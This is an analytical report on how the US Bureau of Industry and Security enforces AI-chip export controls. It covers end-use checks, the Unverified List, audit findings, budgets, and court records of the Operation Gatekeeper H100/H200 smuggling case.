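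BIS told the auditors that this share of bad results, almost 20%, showed that its checks were effective. If most ordinary exports are legitimate, the figure does suggest that specialists were choosing buyers to check better than at random. But it cannot be used to estimate how much trade is diverted, because BIS picked these buyers for their risk, and some of the 544 favorable ratings may have gone to buyers who deceived the inspectors.

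### Why so few checks happen before shipment

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and 54 were pre-license checks. The figures cover every kind of item BIS controls, with no separate count for chips.

Pre-license checks therefore made up about 3% of the total, or about one for every 565 license applications that BIS processed in calendar year 2025. (The two periods differ by three months, which hardly affects the comparison.)

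Only a pre-license check can stop the shipment it concerns. By the time of a post-shipment verification, a diverted server may have been running in Shenzhen for months, and BIS has no practical way to get it back. The visit can still protect later shipments, because BIS can restrict the buyer. A reseller that hopes to keep buying American servers for years has reason to fear such restrictions, unlike a front company set up to place one large order.

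The number 54 understates how much BIS does before shipment, because officials can refuse an application based on company records or intelligence without sending anyone abroad. Pre-license checks are good at exposing a buyer that does not exist or has nowhere to put the equipment, but a real company with a data center can pass one and then resell the chips, and catching it requires a second visit after delivery.

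Making more checks before shipment would also slow licensing. BIS already takes about two months on average to process an application, and the statutory benchmark is 90 days, so a visit that took two months to arrange would use up most of that time. The officers made 88% of the fiscal year 2025 checks, or roughly 1,620 visits. If 11 officers shared that work, each averaged about three visits a week while also traveling and writing reports. Congress has since provided money to hire more officers, but the November 2026 rule has increased the number of chip sales that need a license.

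### The Unverified List

The Unverified List is BIS's public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy it could not confirm through an end-use check. *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, the current rule in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives three examples of grounds for listing: the company cannot show what happened to the goods, officials cannot find or contact the company, or the host government's lack of cooperation prevents the check. BIS does not have to show that the company did anything wrong.

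The EAR contain license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain controlled items without applying for a license. Sellers may not use any of them for a transaction that involves a listed party, so they have to apply for a license instead.

The other effect concerns goods that need no license. Before shipping them, the seller must obtain a signed statement in which the listed party:

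- gives its full physical address, since a post office box alone is not enough
- declares the end use, the final user and the destination country
- promises not to use the goods, or pass them on, in any way the EAR prohibit
- agrees to cooperate with end-use checks on its transactions from the past five years
- agrees to provide copies of the statement and its export records

Someone with authority to bind the company has to sign the statement. One statement can cover repeated shipments of the same items between the same parties if the seller keeps a log of the shipments.

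These requirements make trade with a listed company slower and riskier without prohibiting it. They add little to the controls on advanced chips going to China, which already need a license. They could matter more for a reseller in a country where no license is required. A reseller willing to forge a university order would probably sign a false statement too, but investigators would at least have that statement in writing.

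To get off the list, a company sends a written request, with evidence of its legitimacy, to the director of the Office of Enforcement Analysis. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement makes the final decision. BIS normally removes a company only after completing a successful check, but it can accept another form of verification if the host government is blocking the visit. In April 2025, BIS added 18 parties to the list, including six in Finland and five in China, and removed three in China and two in the United Arab Emirates, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

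### Host-government consent and checks in China

International law does not allow one state's officials to investigate on another's territory without permission, so a BIS officer who arrived unannounced at a factory in Shenzhen would have no right to enter and could cause a diplomatic dispute. Many governments cooperate readily, but China has at times refused altogether.

In China, BIS arranges its visits through the Ministry of Commerce under a 2004 understanding between the two governments. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* explains that certain export license applications also require the Chinese importer to obtain an End-User Statement from the ministry.

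The ministry's control over access affects the quality of checks as well as their number. According to the trade news service Export Compliance Daily (2022), former Commerce Department official Nazak Nikakhtar said the ministry routinely "constrained" the visits when she was in government and sometimes allowed only half a day. That may be enough time to examine a single machine, but in a data center with thousands of chips, an officer could inspect only a sample.

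### The October 2022 policy

On October 7, 2022, the day it introduced the first chip controls, BIS also issued a policy memorandum meant to deter refusals of end-use checks. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes the memorandum's two 60-day periods. If the host government's lack of cooperation prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS puts the company on the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Entity List, a decision it makes jointly with other departments.

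Suppose BIS asked to visit a chip factory in Wuhan on March 1 and the ministry did not respond. BIS would move to put the factory on the Unverified List on April 30. If it listed the factory that day, it would start the process of adding it to the Entity List on June 29, even if the factory's managers had wanted the visit.

BIS changed the EAR at the same time to allow this. In the accompanying rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) clarified that a government's sustained lack of cooperation could be grounds for adding a company to the Entity List. The rule also added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List and removed nine whose legitimacy BIS had since verified. The 31 included Yangtze Memory Technologies, a state-owned company that Wilson Sonsini describes as China's largest maker of NAND flash, the memory used in solid-state drives. For companies already on the Unverified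 List, the second 60-day period started immediately and ended on December 6.

The policy can penalize a company for something its government did. BIS justifies this by saying that it cannot tell whether a company is complying with the EAR if nobody may visit, whoever is to blame. The threat of a penalty also gives Chinese companies a reason to press their own ministry to allow visits. In November 2022, Pan reported in the *South China Morning Post* that affected Chinese companies were contacting US officials to ask for checks.

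Access improved soon afterwards. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) reported that Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, described a "change in attitude" at the ministry in early December 2022. China had allowed no checks for more than two years before the policy. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024), Kevin Kurland, a senior enforcement official, said BIS completed more than 130 checks there in the year after the policy. BIS was then making about 1,500 checks a year worldwide. It also carried out its threat against Russia by moving every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List.

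The end of China's coronavirus lockdowns may explain part of the improvement. Matthew Axelrod, who then led BIS enforcement, said cooperation had improved since that point, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). But Chinese companies were already asking for checks in November 2022, while strict coronavirus controls were still in place, which suggests that the policy had its own effect. The figure of 130 also does not show how long officers had at each site or how many checks they rated favorable.

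The legal basis for the policy remains in force. According to the eCFR, the EAR still said in July 2026 that a host government's sustained failure to schedule and facilitate checks on Unverified List companies was grounds for adding those companies to the Entity List. The 60-day periods are less certain because they come from the memorandum, and BIS can stop applying them without amending the EAR.

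If a company itself obstructs a check, BIS can add it to the Entity List without either waiting period. Giving false information or deliberately delaying the check can be enough, even without an outright refusal. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS added 32 entities to the list in September 2025, 23 of them in China, for reasons that included evading end-use checks.

### Checking the approved buyers of H200 chips

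Verifying buyers in China became more important when BIS opened the way to H200 sales in January 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter has to supply a set of certifications. Some concern the American market, such as a cap on shipments to China at half the volume that US customers have received. Those that bear on diversion, as BIS set them out in the rule, are:

- The chips are not for military use or a military user, and no party to the transaction is on the Entity List.
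- The final recipient has described how it screens its customers, so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely.
- The exporter has given BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other countries, or with headquarters there.
- The exporter has described the physical security at the recipient's site.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

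The laboratory test is the only one of these conditions that requires an outside party to examine something physical. It can confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the license allows, but not who will use them. Most of the information about the buyer comes from the buyer, through the exporter. BIS promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant certifications by whatever methods it considered appropriate, but it did not require a pre-license check or any other visit.

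BIS licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). The entries were labeled "Approved, not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). With so few deliveries, BIS could have learned little about these buyers from post-shipment verifications and would have had to find any problems before issuing the licenses.

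On November 7, 2026, The New York Times reported that New Matrix, a company BIS had cleared to assemble H200s into servers, had an empty office at its listed address in a Beijing industrial park (summarized in Times of AI's *NYT*, 2026). The company was 17 months old, the building's directory did not list it, and the park's management office had no record of it. In September the newspaper had found an apparently unused office at another approved company, Maginfra. People familiar with the approvals said BIS had cleared about two dozen Chinese companies to buy or handle H200s, including well-known ones such as Baidu and BYD.

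The newspaper also found possible links to companies on the Entity List. Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road or its founder. BIS added Wise Road, a private equity firm, to the list in 2024. Analysts linked Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker on the list. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

An empty office does not prove diversion, because New Matrix may work from another site or may not have started operating because so few chips had arrived. But an officer who found nobody at the listed address would have had grounds for an unverified rating after a single visit. The links to Wise Road are harder to judge. Even if they are real, the approval may have complied with the rules, because the Entity List currently applies only to the parties named on it. The certifications on security and customer screening concern the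 final recipient of the chips, so they may provide little information about a company that assembles servers for someone else.

A BIS spokesman replied that the agency carefully reviews all applications for national security risks, and pointed to the $324 million in penalties it imposed in 2025 and the more than 90 enforcement officers it had hired in 2026. Those figures do not address the specific criticism, and the reported reply does not mention whether anyone visited either company before BIS approved it. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the newspaper she doubted either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to make sure buyers followed the license terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

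Pressure to approve sales quickly may have left less time for checks. Three people familiar with the matter said Kessler had pushed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

BIS may still be able to inspect many of the chips before they reach their final users. Nvidia told the newspaper that China was strictly limiting H200 imports, and Times of AI cites a Reuters report from the same week that about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong. Once the chips go to mainland data centers, officers will need the Ministry of Commerce's help to see them.

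## What audits found about end-use checks

The May 4, 2026 audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General provides the most detailed public evidence on how well BIS runs its end-use checks. The auditors studied checks on goods that might be reaching Russia and Belarus after BIS imposed strict controls on both countries in February 2022. They did not examine AI chips, but chip buyers go through the same process, so some of the weaknesses probably affect chip enforcement too.

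### How the auditors worked

The audit covered fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks worldwide. BIS's case management system labeled 676 of them as mainly about Russia or Belarus. The auditors reviewed the files for 157 of those 676 checks: all 38 unfavorable checks, all 94 unverified ones, and 25 of the 544 favorable ones, which they picked by judgment. They also interviewed the eight specialists who chose which buyers to visit and the supervisors who approved those choices.

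Percentages based on the 157 files cannot be applied to all 676, because 132 of the 157 concerned checks with a bad result. The auditors relied on files and interviews and did not visit foreign buyers, so they could not tell whether a buyer with a favorable rating had deceived the officer.

The auditors had also planned to examine how BIS prosecutes violations, but BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases it had opened on exports to Russia or Belarus, too few to assess. A case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close, which leaves little time before the five-year deadline for starting a penalty case.

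### Choosing which buyers to visit

BIS has written guidelines on which transactions count as high risk, but most of the eight specialists did not know about them or did not use them. One specialist searched for transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. None prepared a risk assessment for their region or kept records of the analysis behind their choices.

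Some variation is reasonable because a specialist who covers Türkiye should look for different things from one who covers Hong Kong, and the auditors accepted that specialists need flexibility. The missing records are harder to justify because, without them, a supervisor cannot tell whether a specialist passed over a riskier shipment, and BIS cannot find out which search methods catch diverters.

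The specialists search shipping records by hand and track candidates in spreadsheets. A senior BIS official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack." BIS's software does not suggest candidates or raise an alert when a transaction has several warning signs. Specialists also type the details of each chosen shipment into the case management system. Some new specialists lack the clearance to search certain databases, so experienced colleagues give them spreadsheets of extracted data.

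If a reseller in Kuala Lumpur shared a phone number with a company that failed an end-use check two years ago, software could match the two records automatically, but a specialist with a spreadsheet would find the link only if they thought to look for it.

### Missing records and missed follow-up

For 111 of the 157 files, or 71%, the case management system lacked shipping records, evidence from the visit or other supporting documents. Only 25 of the checks were favorable, so documents were missing for at least 86 of the 132 checks with bad results, the ones for which investigators are most likely to need evidence later.

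BIS's guidelines required only the officer's trip report to be in the system, so the figure is less serious than it seems. When the auditors asked, specialists produced additional documents, stored elsewhere, for 79 of the 111 checks. For seven checks, they could not find any documents, not even the trip report. The larger problem is that supervisors decide the final rating from what is in the system, so they often relied on the officer's summary without seeing the supporting photographs, emails or invoices.

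The auditors also found that specialists had not created the required investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. BIS said they should have, and attributed the omissions to a lack of oversight or to staff having taken other action instead.

Follow-up on the unverified checks was weaker. A specialist is supposed to put the buyer on the internal Watch List within days of closing the check. Of the 94 unverified checks, specialists did this on time for 26, late for 53 and never for 15. Of the late listings, 23 took more than a year, and the longest delay was 706 days. Specialists made 19 of the late listings only after the auditors asked about them, so more than a third of these buyers were missing from the list when the auditors began asking. BIS blamed the workload at the height of the Russia sanctions.

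Only eight of the 94 checks led to an entry on the public Unverified List, all of them in fiscal year 2023. This low number is weaker evidence of failure, because an unverified rating does not always call for a nomination to the list. But specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated the buyers in 19 other cases. In one, a company supposedly in Hong Kong had no location there and did not respond to BIS. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors attributed this to staff turnover.

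### BIS's response

The auditors pointed out that BIS checks less than 1% of the items the United States exports each year, and concluded that such a low rate gave no assurance that the checks were reducing the threat. BIS replied that the vast majority of US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm goods, do not justify a security visit.

BIS overstated its point about jurisdiction, since most ordinary commercial goods are subject to the EAR even though few need a license. But it was right that the 1% figure is a poor measure. The total includes soybeans and car parts, so BIS could visit every buyer of advanced chips and still check less than 1% of exports. One visit can also cover many shipments. Comparing checks with license applications is somewhat better, though still imprecise because many checks concern goods that needed no license. The 1,840 checks in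 fiscal year 2025 equal about 6% of the applications BIS processed that calendar year. The share of high-risk transactions that BIS checks would be more useful, but nobody can calculate it until BIS defines "high-risk" consistently.

The rate of almost 20% that BIS cited as proof that its checks were effective combines two kinds of result. Officers found signs of a violation in 38 checks, or 5.6% of the total, and could not reach a conclusion in another 94.

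The 20% is also compatible with very different rates of diversion among all shipments. Suppose 100,000 shipments a year could plausibly end up in Russia, and BIS checks the 2,000 most suspicious and finds problems with 400. If 0.5% of the remaining shipments are also bad, the rate for all shipments is

(400 + 490) / 100,000 = 0.9%.

If 5% of the remaining shipments are bad, the rate is

(400 + 4,900) / 100,000 = 5.3%.

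BIS would report the same 20% in both cases. It could learn more by also visiting a small random sample of buyers. If the random visits found far fewer problems, that would be good evidence that specialists were choosing well which buyers to check.

Finally, BIS argued that it had only 11 export control officers during the period. This explains why it made so few checks, but not why specialists failed to put buyers on an internal list after an officer had already traveled to do a check.

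BIS accepted four of the auditors' six recommendations, including written procedures for choosing which buyers to check and a way to confirm that specialists complete follow-up. It declined to study the cost of automated tools, saying it was already working on them as funding allowed, and the auditors accepted that answer. BIS also refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that an arbitrary target would push officers to rush. The auditors disagreed, noting that BIS already sets annual targets for the number of checks. Their argument is stronger because BIS could estimate how many checks it needs without giving officers quotas.

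### The 2020 audit found similar problems

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had already reported several of these findings in *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020), which covered checks from fiscal years 2015 to 2017, years before the chip controls. The auditors interviewed six of the seven specialists then in the unit and found that each had a personal method for choosing buyers to check. The specialists searched transactions that were between one month and three years old.

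BIS's records of the checks were also unreliable. For the five targeting criteria the auditors tested, the reason a specialist had recorded for a check matched the criterion no more than 66% of the time. About 46% of the 3,106 completed checks had the same opening and closing date in the system, so managers could not tell how long the work had taken. Sentinel teams submitted only 10 of 39 trip reports within the 30-day deadline, and specialists entered the results of two trips 463 days after the teams had returned. Twenty-seven checks were still open although the visits were over, including two on exports from 2010 and 2011, for which the time limit for a penalty had probably expired.

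One test in the same audit supports BIS's view that crude screening has limited value. The auditors compared the names on BIS's restricted-party lists with export filings and found more than 1,300 possible matches. BIS examined 40 of them and found that 39 had a different address from the listed party. BIS already knew about the other one. A company with a different address could still be the listed party, because it may have moved or opened a second office, but the result shows how much work simple name matching can create for a small staff.

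BIS agreed in 2020 to develop standard procedures. When the auditors returned, they found the resulting guides explained how to enter data but not how to choose which buyers to check. This history makes the 2026 findings more serious. The Russia sanctions may explain a backlog in 2022, but specialists were already using inconsistent methods and entering results late several years earlier.

### The Senate report and BIS's computer systems

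The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) deals more directly with chips, although mostly with ordinary semiconductors found in Russian weapons. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote it while a Democratic administration was running BIS, so party rivalry is unlikely to explain its harsh tone. BIS officials briefed the staff, who also saw a demonstration of the agency's computer systems.

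BIS told the subcommittee that it had made 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, nearly twice the 676 that the auditors counted for the same two years. The auditors counted only checks labeled in the system as primarily about Russia or Belarus, so BIS was probably using a broader definition. A BIS official said about 25% of checks are unfavorable or unverified on average. If that is right, problems turned up slightly less often than average in the checks that BIS defended as effective because almost 20% had bad results.

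The subcommittee's best evidence comes from countries where BIS made few or no checks. Combined exports from four American chipmakers to Armenia and Georgia nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022, and by 2023 their exports to Armenia were almost 12 times the 2021 level. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS made five checks in Armenia and none in Georgia. It generally visited countries outside its officers' territories only every two or three years, when it sent a Sentinel team that might complete 25 to 30 checks in a week. At five or six visits a day, a team can establish whether a company exists but has little time to inspect a data center.

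BIS built its core computer systems in 2006 and has only patched them since. In the licensing system, staff could search for only one company at a time, and some fields required an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company recorded as "Incorporated". The case management system could not search the text inside documents and did not accept Excel files, which BIS analysts used for much of their work. The subcommittee also cited a 2022 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in which BIS staff estimated they spent about 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analyzing it.

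BIS officials estimated that modern systems would cost $100 million, either at once or over four years. In its 2025 budget request, BIS asked for $3.5 million to begin modernizing its technology, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

The subcommittee blamed only some of the problems on a lack of money. It found that BIS had reviewed the compliance programs of only four semiconductor-related companies between fiscal year 2022 and May 2024, all on a voluntary basis. BIS also acknowledged that it had never brought a case based on a company's awareness of a "high probability" of a violation, although such awareness counts as knowledge under the EAR. This criticism is partly out of date, because BIS has since relied on "reason to know" in its case against Cadence.

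### Which findings apply to AI chips

The failures to update the Watch List matter most for chips, especially now that the November 2026 rule sends more sales through licensing. Suppose an officer visited the reseller in Kuala Lumpur in 2025, could not find a server it had bought and recommended an unverified rating. If the specialist never put the reseller on the Watch List, its next purchase could go through licensing without the extra screening. A search by name might also miss the reseller, because Malaysian companies often have "Sdn. Bhd." in their names, which staff can write without the periods or in full as "Sendirian Berhad".

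Poor records would also make chip controls harder to enforce. If the first officer's photographs of serial numbers are on a former colleague's computer, the second officer cannot tell whether the servers in the room are the ones in the photographs. A specialist looking for a suspicious chip buyer has to search by hand through the same millions of records as one looking for exports to Russia.

The audits' percentages do not apply to chip checks. They cover two years in which new sanctions had greatly increased the specialists' workload, and that period ended before BIS widened the chip controls in late 2023. Chip buyers may also be easier to monitor, because fewer companies can run hundreds of AI servers than buy ordinary electronic parts, and BIS already has officers in Singapore, Hong Kong, Taipei and Beijing. BIS may therefore follow up on chip checks more carefully, but neither audit tested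 that.

The Government Accountability Office also found that BIS had removed conditions from some licenses after the reviewing agencies had agreed on them, a practice that could affect chip licenses. Defense Department officials said this had happened with seven licenses. GAO reported that BIS acknowledged five, saying the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the transaction. If BIS removes a limit on resale or remote use, an officer who later visits the buyer has no such condition to enforce. Energy Department officials also said they did not always know when BIS had prepared a report on a foreign buyer's reliability, because BIS kept those reports in a separate classified system.

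### Staff and money

BIS has asked for much more enforcement money than Congress has provided. The table's figures come from BIS's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025); *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), the testimony of BIS's head, Kessler; and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. A federal fiscal year begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year.

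| Fiscal year | Status | All of BIS | Export Enforcement | Enforcement positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Appropriated | $191 million | $86 million | 247 |
| 2026 | Requested | $303 million | $192 million | 473 |
| 2026 | Appropriated | $235 million | $122 million | 299 |
| 2027 | Requested | $450 million | $301 million | 669 |

The total stayed at $191 million in fiscal year 2025. For 2026, the House Appropriations Committee supported the full $303 million and the Senate committee supported $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress approved $235 million in an act that became law on January 23, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Export Enforcement therefore got about a third of the extra money it had requested and less than a quarter of the extra positions.

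BIS justified the 2026 request partly by its caseload. It reported an average of 23 cases per field agent, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents doing similar work. Elsewhere in the same document, BIS reported 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. It had about 150 criminal investigators and wanted 193 more, which would have cut the average from 23 to roughly 10. If all 52 positions it gained went to agents and the number of cases did not change, the average would still be about 17.

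The number of officials abroad has grown faster. BIS had 12 officers overseas in mid-2025. In July 2026, Kessler put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25 and asked for money to raise it to 65. He was describing what the budget would support, so some of the 25 posts may have been vacant.

GAO found that 52 of BIS's 585 funded positions were vacant at the end of fiscal year 2024. It also found that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016 and could not provide the model it said it had used to calculate its staffing needs. BIS accepted GAO's recommendation to develop a plan. Until it has one, Congress has little basis for judging whether 669 enforcement positions would be too many or too few.

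BIS said it had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026, but the number of enforcement positions had grown by only 52 since 2024. If both figures count the same kinds of jobs, at least 38 of the hires must have filled vacancies or replaced people who had left. The hiring figure does not show how many of the new officers work abroad.

BIS increased its end-use checks before most of this money arrived. It completed just over 1,440 in fiscal year 2024 and 1,840 in fiscal year 2025, a rise of more than a quarter, while its total budget stayed the same. BIS may have used its staff better, or it may have made the kind of shorter visits it warned about when it refused to set a target.

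## How investigators trace shell-company networks

An end-use check can show that a foreign buyer does not exist, but it rarely reveals who set the buyer up or who paid for the chips. Agents trace those people through company registrations, bank records, export filings and messages. These records often lead to shell companies, which do little or no business of their own and exist mainly to hide someone else's part in a transaction.

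Most of this work is secret until prosecutors file charges, so court documents are the main public evidence of it. To support a criminal complaint, an agent swears an affidavit that only has to establish probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. The agent can leave out facts not needed for that purpose. A grand jury applies the same standard when it approves an indictment, and it normally hears only the prosecution's evidence. A plea agreement is stronger evidence because the defendant admits the facts in it, although the two sides negotiate what it covers.

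### How a case starts

A failed end-use check is supposed to produce an investigative lead. In the ALX Solutions case, agents had the result of a failed check in Singapore and found third-party payments by comparing the company's export records with its bank records. The Department of Justice alleges that the exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025.

Export filings are another source of leads. Exporters must file an electronic declaration for most shipments worth $2,500 or more, and for any shipment that needs a license. The declaration names the exporter and the recipient, describes the goods and gives their export classification code, which identifies the controls that apply. Agents can search these filings without alerting the company.

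Banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury Department. In November 2023, FinCEN and BIS asked banks to put the same keyword in every report about suspected export control evasion so that analysts could find these reports. Federal law generally forbids banks from revealing that they have filed a report, and court documents rarely mention one, so nobody outside the government can tell how many chip cases began with a bank report.

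Suppliers and people who handle the goods can also alert BIS. A server manufacturer may notice that a customer's explanations keep changing, or a warehouse worker may see someone covering labels. These tips can arrive while agents can still stop the chips from leaving the country.

### Operation Gatekeeper: the orders and the money

The most detailed public record of a chip investigation comes from Operation Gatekeeper, a case in Houston. In October 2025, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, reported that US Attorney Nicholas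 Ganjei called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". Yet the company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China.

The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, reconstructed the purchases from Hsu's plea agreement and other court documents. In October 2024, Hsu bought 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips, from Lenovo for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the final user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November, a courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

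Naming an American user made the sale look domestic. A domestic sale requires no export license or export declaration, so BIS's data would have shown nothing unusual until somebody shipped the boards abroad.

Bank records connected the next order to a customer in Hong Kong. On January 15, 2025, a logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards. The matching transfers were significant because Hsu had told Lenovo that the chips were for an AI company in Thailand. By themselves, the transfers would prove little, since honest resellers also pay suppliers with their customers' money.

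In February, Hsu tried to export the first 32 of these boards through Atlanta, and BIS agents detained the boards. A detention is a temporary hold while officials work out whether a shipment is legal. If they decide it is not, they can seize the goods, and the government can then ask a court for permanent ownership.

The detention stopped one shipment, but on March 14 Hao Global arranged to collect more chips from Lenovo's distribution center, and they reached a New York warehouse the next day. BIS could have tried to cut off Hsu's supply with a temporary denial order, but that would have alerted everyone in the network that agents were watching. Lenovo told The Wire China that Hsu had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and that the company had cooperated fully with the authorities. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

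The $160 million figure was roughly the price of the 7,000 or more chips that Hsu initially agreed to buy, according to The Wire China, not the value of the chips that reached China. The two orders described above total $66.4 million, which fits the agents' estimate that Hao Global bought at least $60 million worth. BIS stopped some of those chips in Atlanta.

### The New Jersey warehouse

Two BIS special agents described the next stage in sworn affidavits. Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, set out the case against Benlin Yuan, who ran a data center services company in Virginia. O'Neill (2025), in a separate *Criminal Complaint*, set out the case against Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in Brooklyn.

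Around May 10, 2025, agents received information about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. It is not clear who tipped them off. That day they interviewed a representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse. The representative said that a Chinese company sent orders listing the weight and size of each shipment but not its contents, and that "engineers" came to inspect the goods before they were shipped on. The representative also gave agents photographs of opened Nvidia boxes. Fourteen pallets were already in the warehouse and another 26 were on the way.

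Two days later, a Mandarin-speaking undercover agent visited the warehouse and watched two men cover Nvidia labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that agents could not find anywhere else. One of the men said the new labels were for "export purposes" and that they should not discuss the details. The agent returned on May 13 with a colleague and found boxes marked "Adapter Group". BIS removed the goods, which it later valued at about $30.3 million. They included 91 H200 baseboards, enough for 728 chips.

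The false description gave agents a term to search for in export filings. They found that a New York shipping company had been declaring "adapter" shipments since March 12, with an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the final destination. The company stated in each filing that no license was required and left the classification code blank.

The filings named a company in Colorado as the exporter. When agents visited its address, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. They also could not find a valid bank account or any business activity for it. The contact person on the shipping documents worked for a technology company in Shenzhen. Agents also found a bill of lading from mid-March for 23 "Sandkyan" items going to Fortune Global in Hong Kong. They believed these were Nvidia chips because the description matched the one on the disguised boxes. That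 inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than the contents of the boxes agents opened.

### The $1 million payment

The intended recipients did not realize that BIS had taken the chips. They thought the undercover agent was a thief, and on May 20 a man connected to the Hong Kong buyer contacted him. The man offered $1 million for the goods, on condition that his side could inspect them first.

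This gave BIS a chance to identify more of the network, because the buyers had to name six inspectors to arrange the inspection. Agents found that at least four of them worked for Yuan's company. On May 27, undercover agents watched the inspectors open the boxes and compare them with photographs of the original and altered labels. The buyers then wired $1 million to a bank account the government had set up. When three trucks arrived the next morning, BIS agents formally detained the goods.

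In messages that agents obtained, one participant told the others to "dissolve this group chat" and delete everyone. The messages also show that in June, after BIS had asked for documents about the goods, a senior employee of Yuan's Chinese parent company circulated notes on how to explain the purchase. The notes described one possible buyer, another Colorado company, as "a shell company that cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS". They also warned that naming a Singapore company instead might lead BIS to its bank records.

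On May 28, an employee of Yuan's company who was helping investigators told agents that another shipment was in the company's office. He later gave them photographs, the labels he had removed and the bill of lading. Agents followed the shipment to a warehouse that normally handled only imports. The packing list named a recipient in Germany and gave the same Colorado address as the shipments to Canada. After agents visited, someone changed the paperwork to show a buyer in Taiwan. BIS detained the shipment and found 85 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model, worth about $663,000.

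### The charges in Houston

Prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to violate ECRA and Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods. Both had pleaded not guilty by early 2026 and faced a jury trial.

The case against Yuan depends on what he understood. He joined the discussions on May 21, more than a week after BIS had taken the chips from the warehouse. When a participant asked him to make sure the inspectors did not mention China, he replied "Alright". He later told colleagues that investigators would probably notice if they manipulated the documents. Prosecutors can argue that he knew the chips were going to China illegally and helped hide it. His lawyers could point out that he asked how the Hong Kong company was connected to the goods and wanted the answer to be "based on the facts". He also objected to putting false labels on the 85 chips, though the cooperating employee said this was because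 Yuan thought they would look suspicious.

Much of the evidence against Gong comes from a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses", in which he told workers where to go and when. One worker told agents that Gong had hired and paid him. The defense could suggest that this worker hoped for leniency, because agents had arrested him on an immigration charge, but the messages support much of his account. He also said that Gong never explained why the boxes needed new labels. To convict Gong, prosecutors have to show that he knew the chips were for illegal export.

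Hsu's guilty plea greatly strengthens the evidence about his own conduct. He faced up to ten years in prison for smuggling, and Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reported that he had agreed to cooperate and could get a shorter sentence. The court scheduled his sentencing for February 18, 2026, but news outlets do not appear to have reported a sentence. Courts often postpone sentencing while a defendant cooperates.

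On the day prosecutors announced the case in December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The earlier exports were still illegal because each had required a license and Hsu had none.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

BIS found the New Jersey chips because someone came forward with information. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that the person did so "out of the goodness of their heart". He argued that BIS should be able to pay people for such information, perhaps with a share of the penalty.

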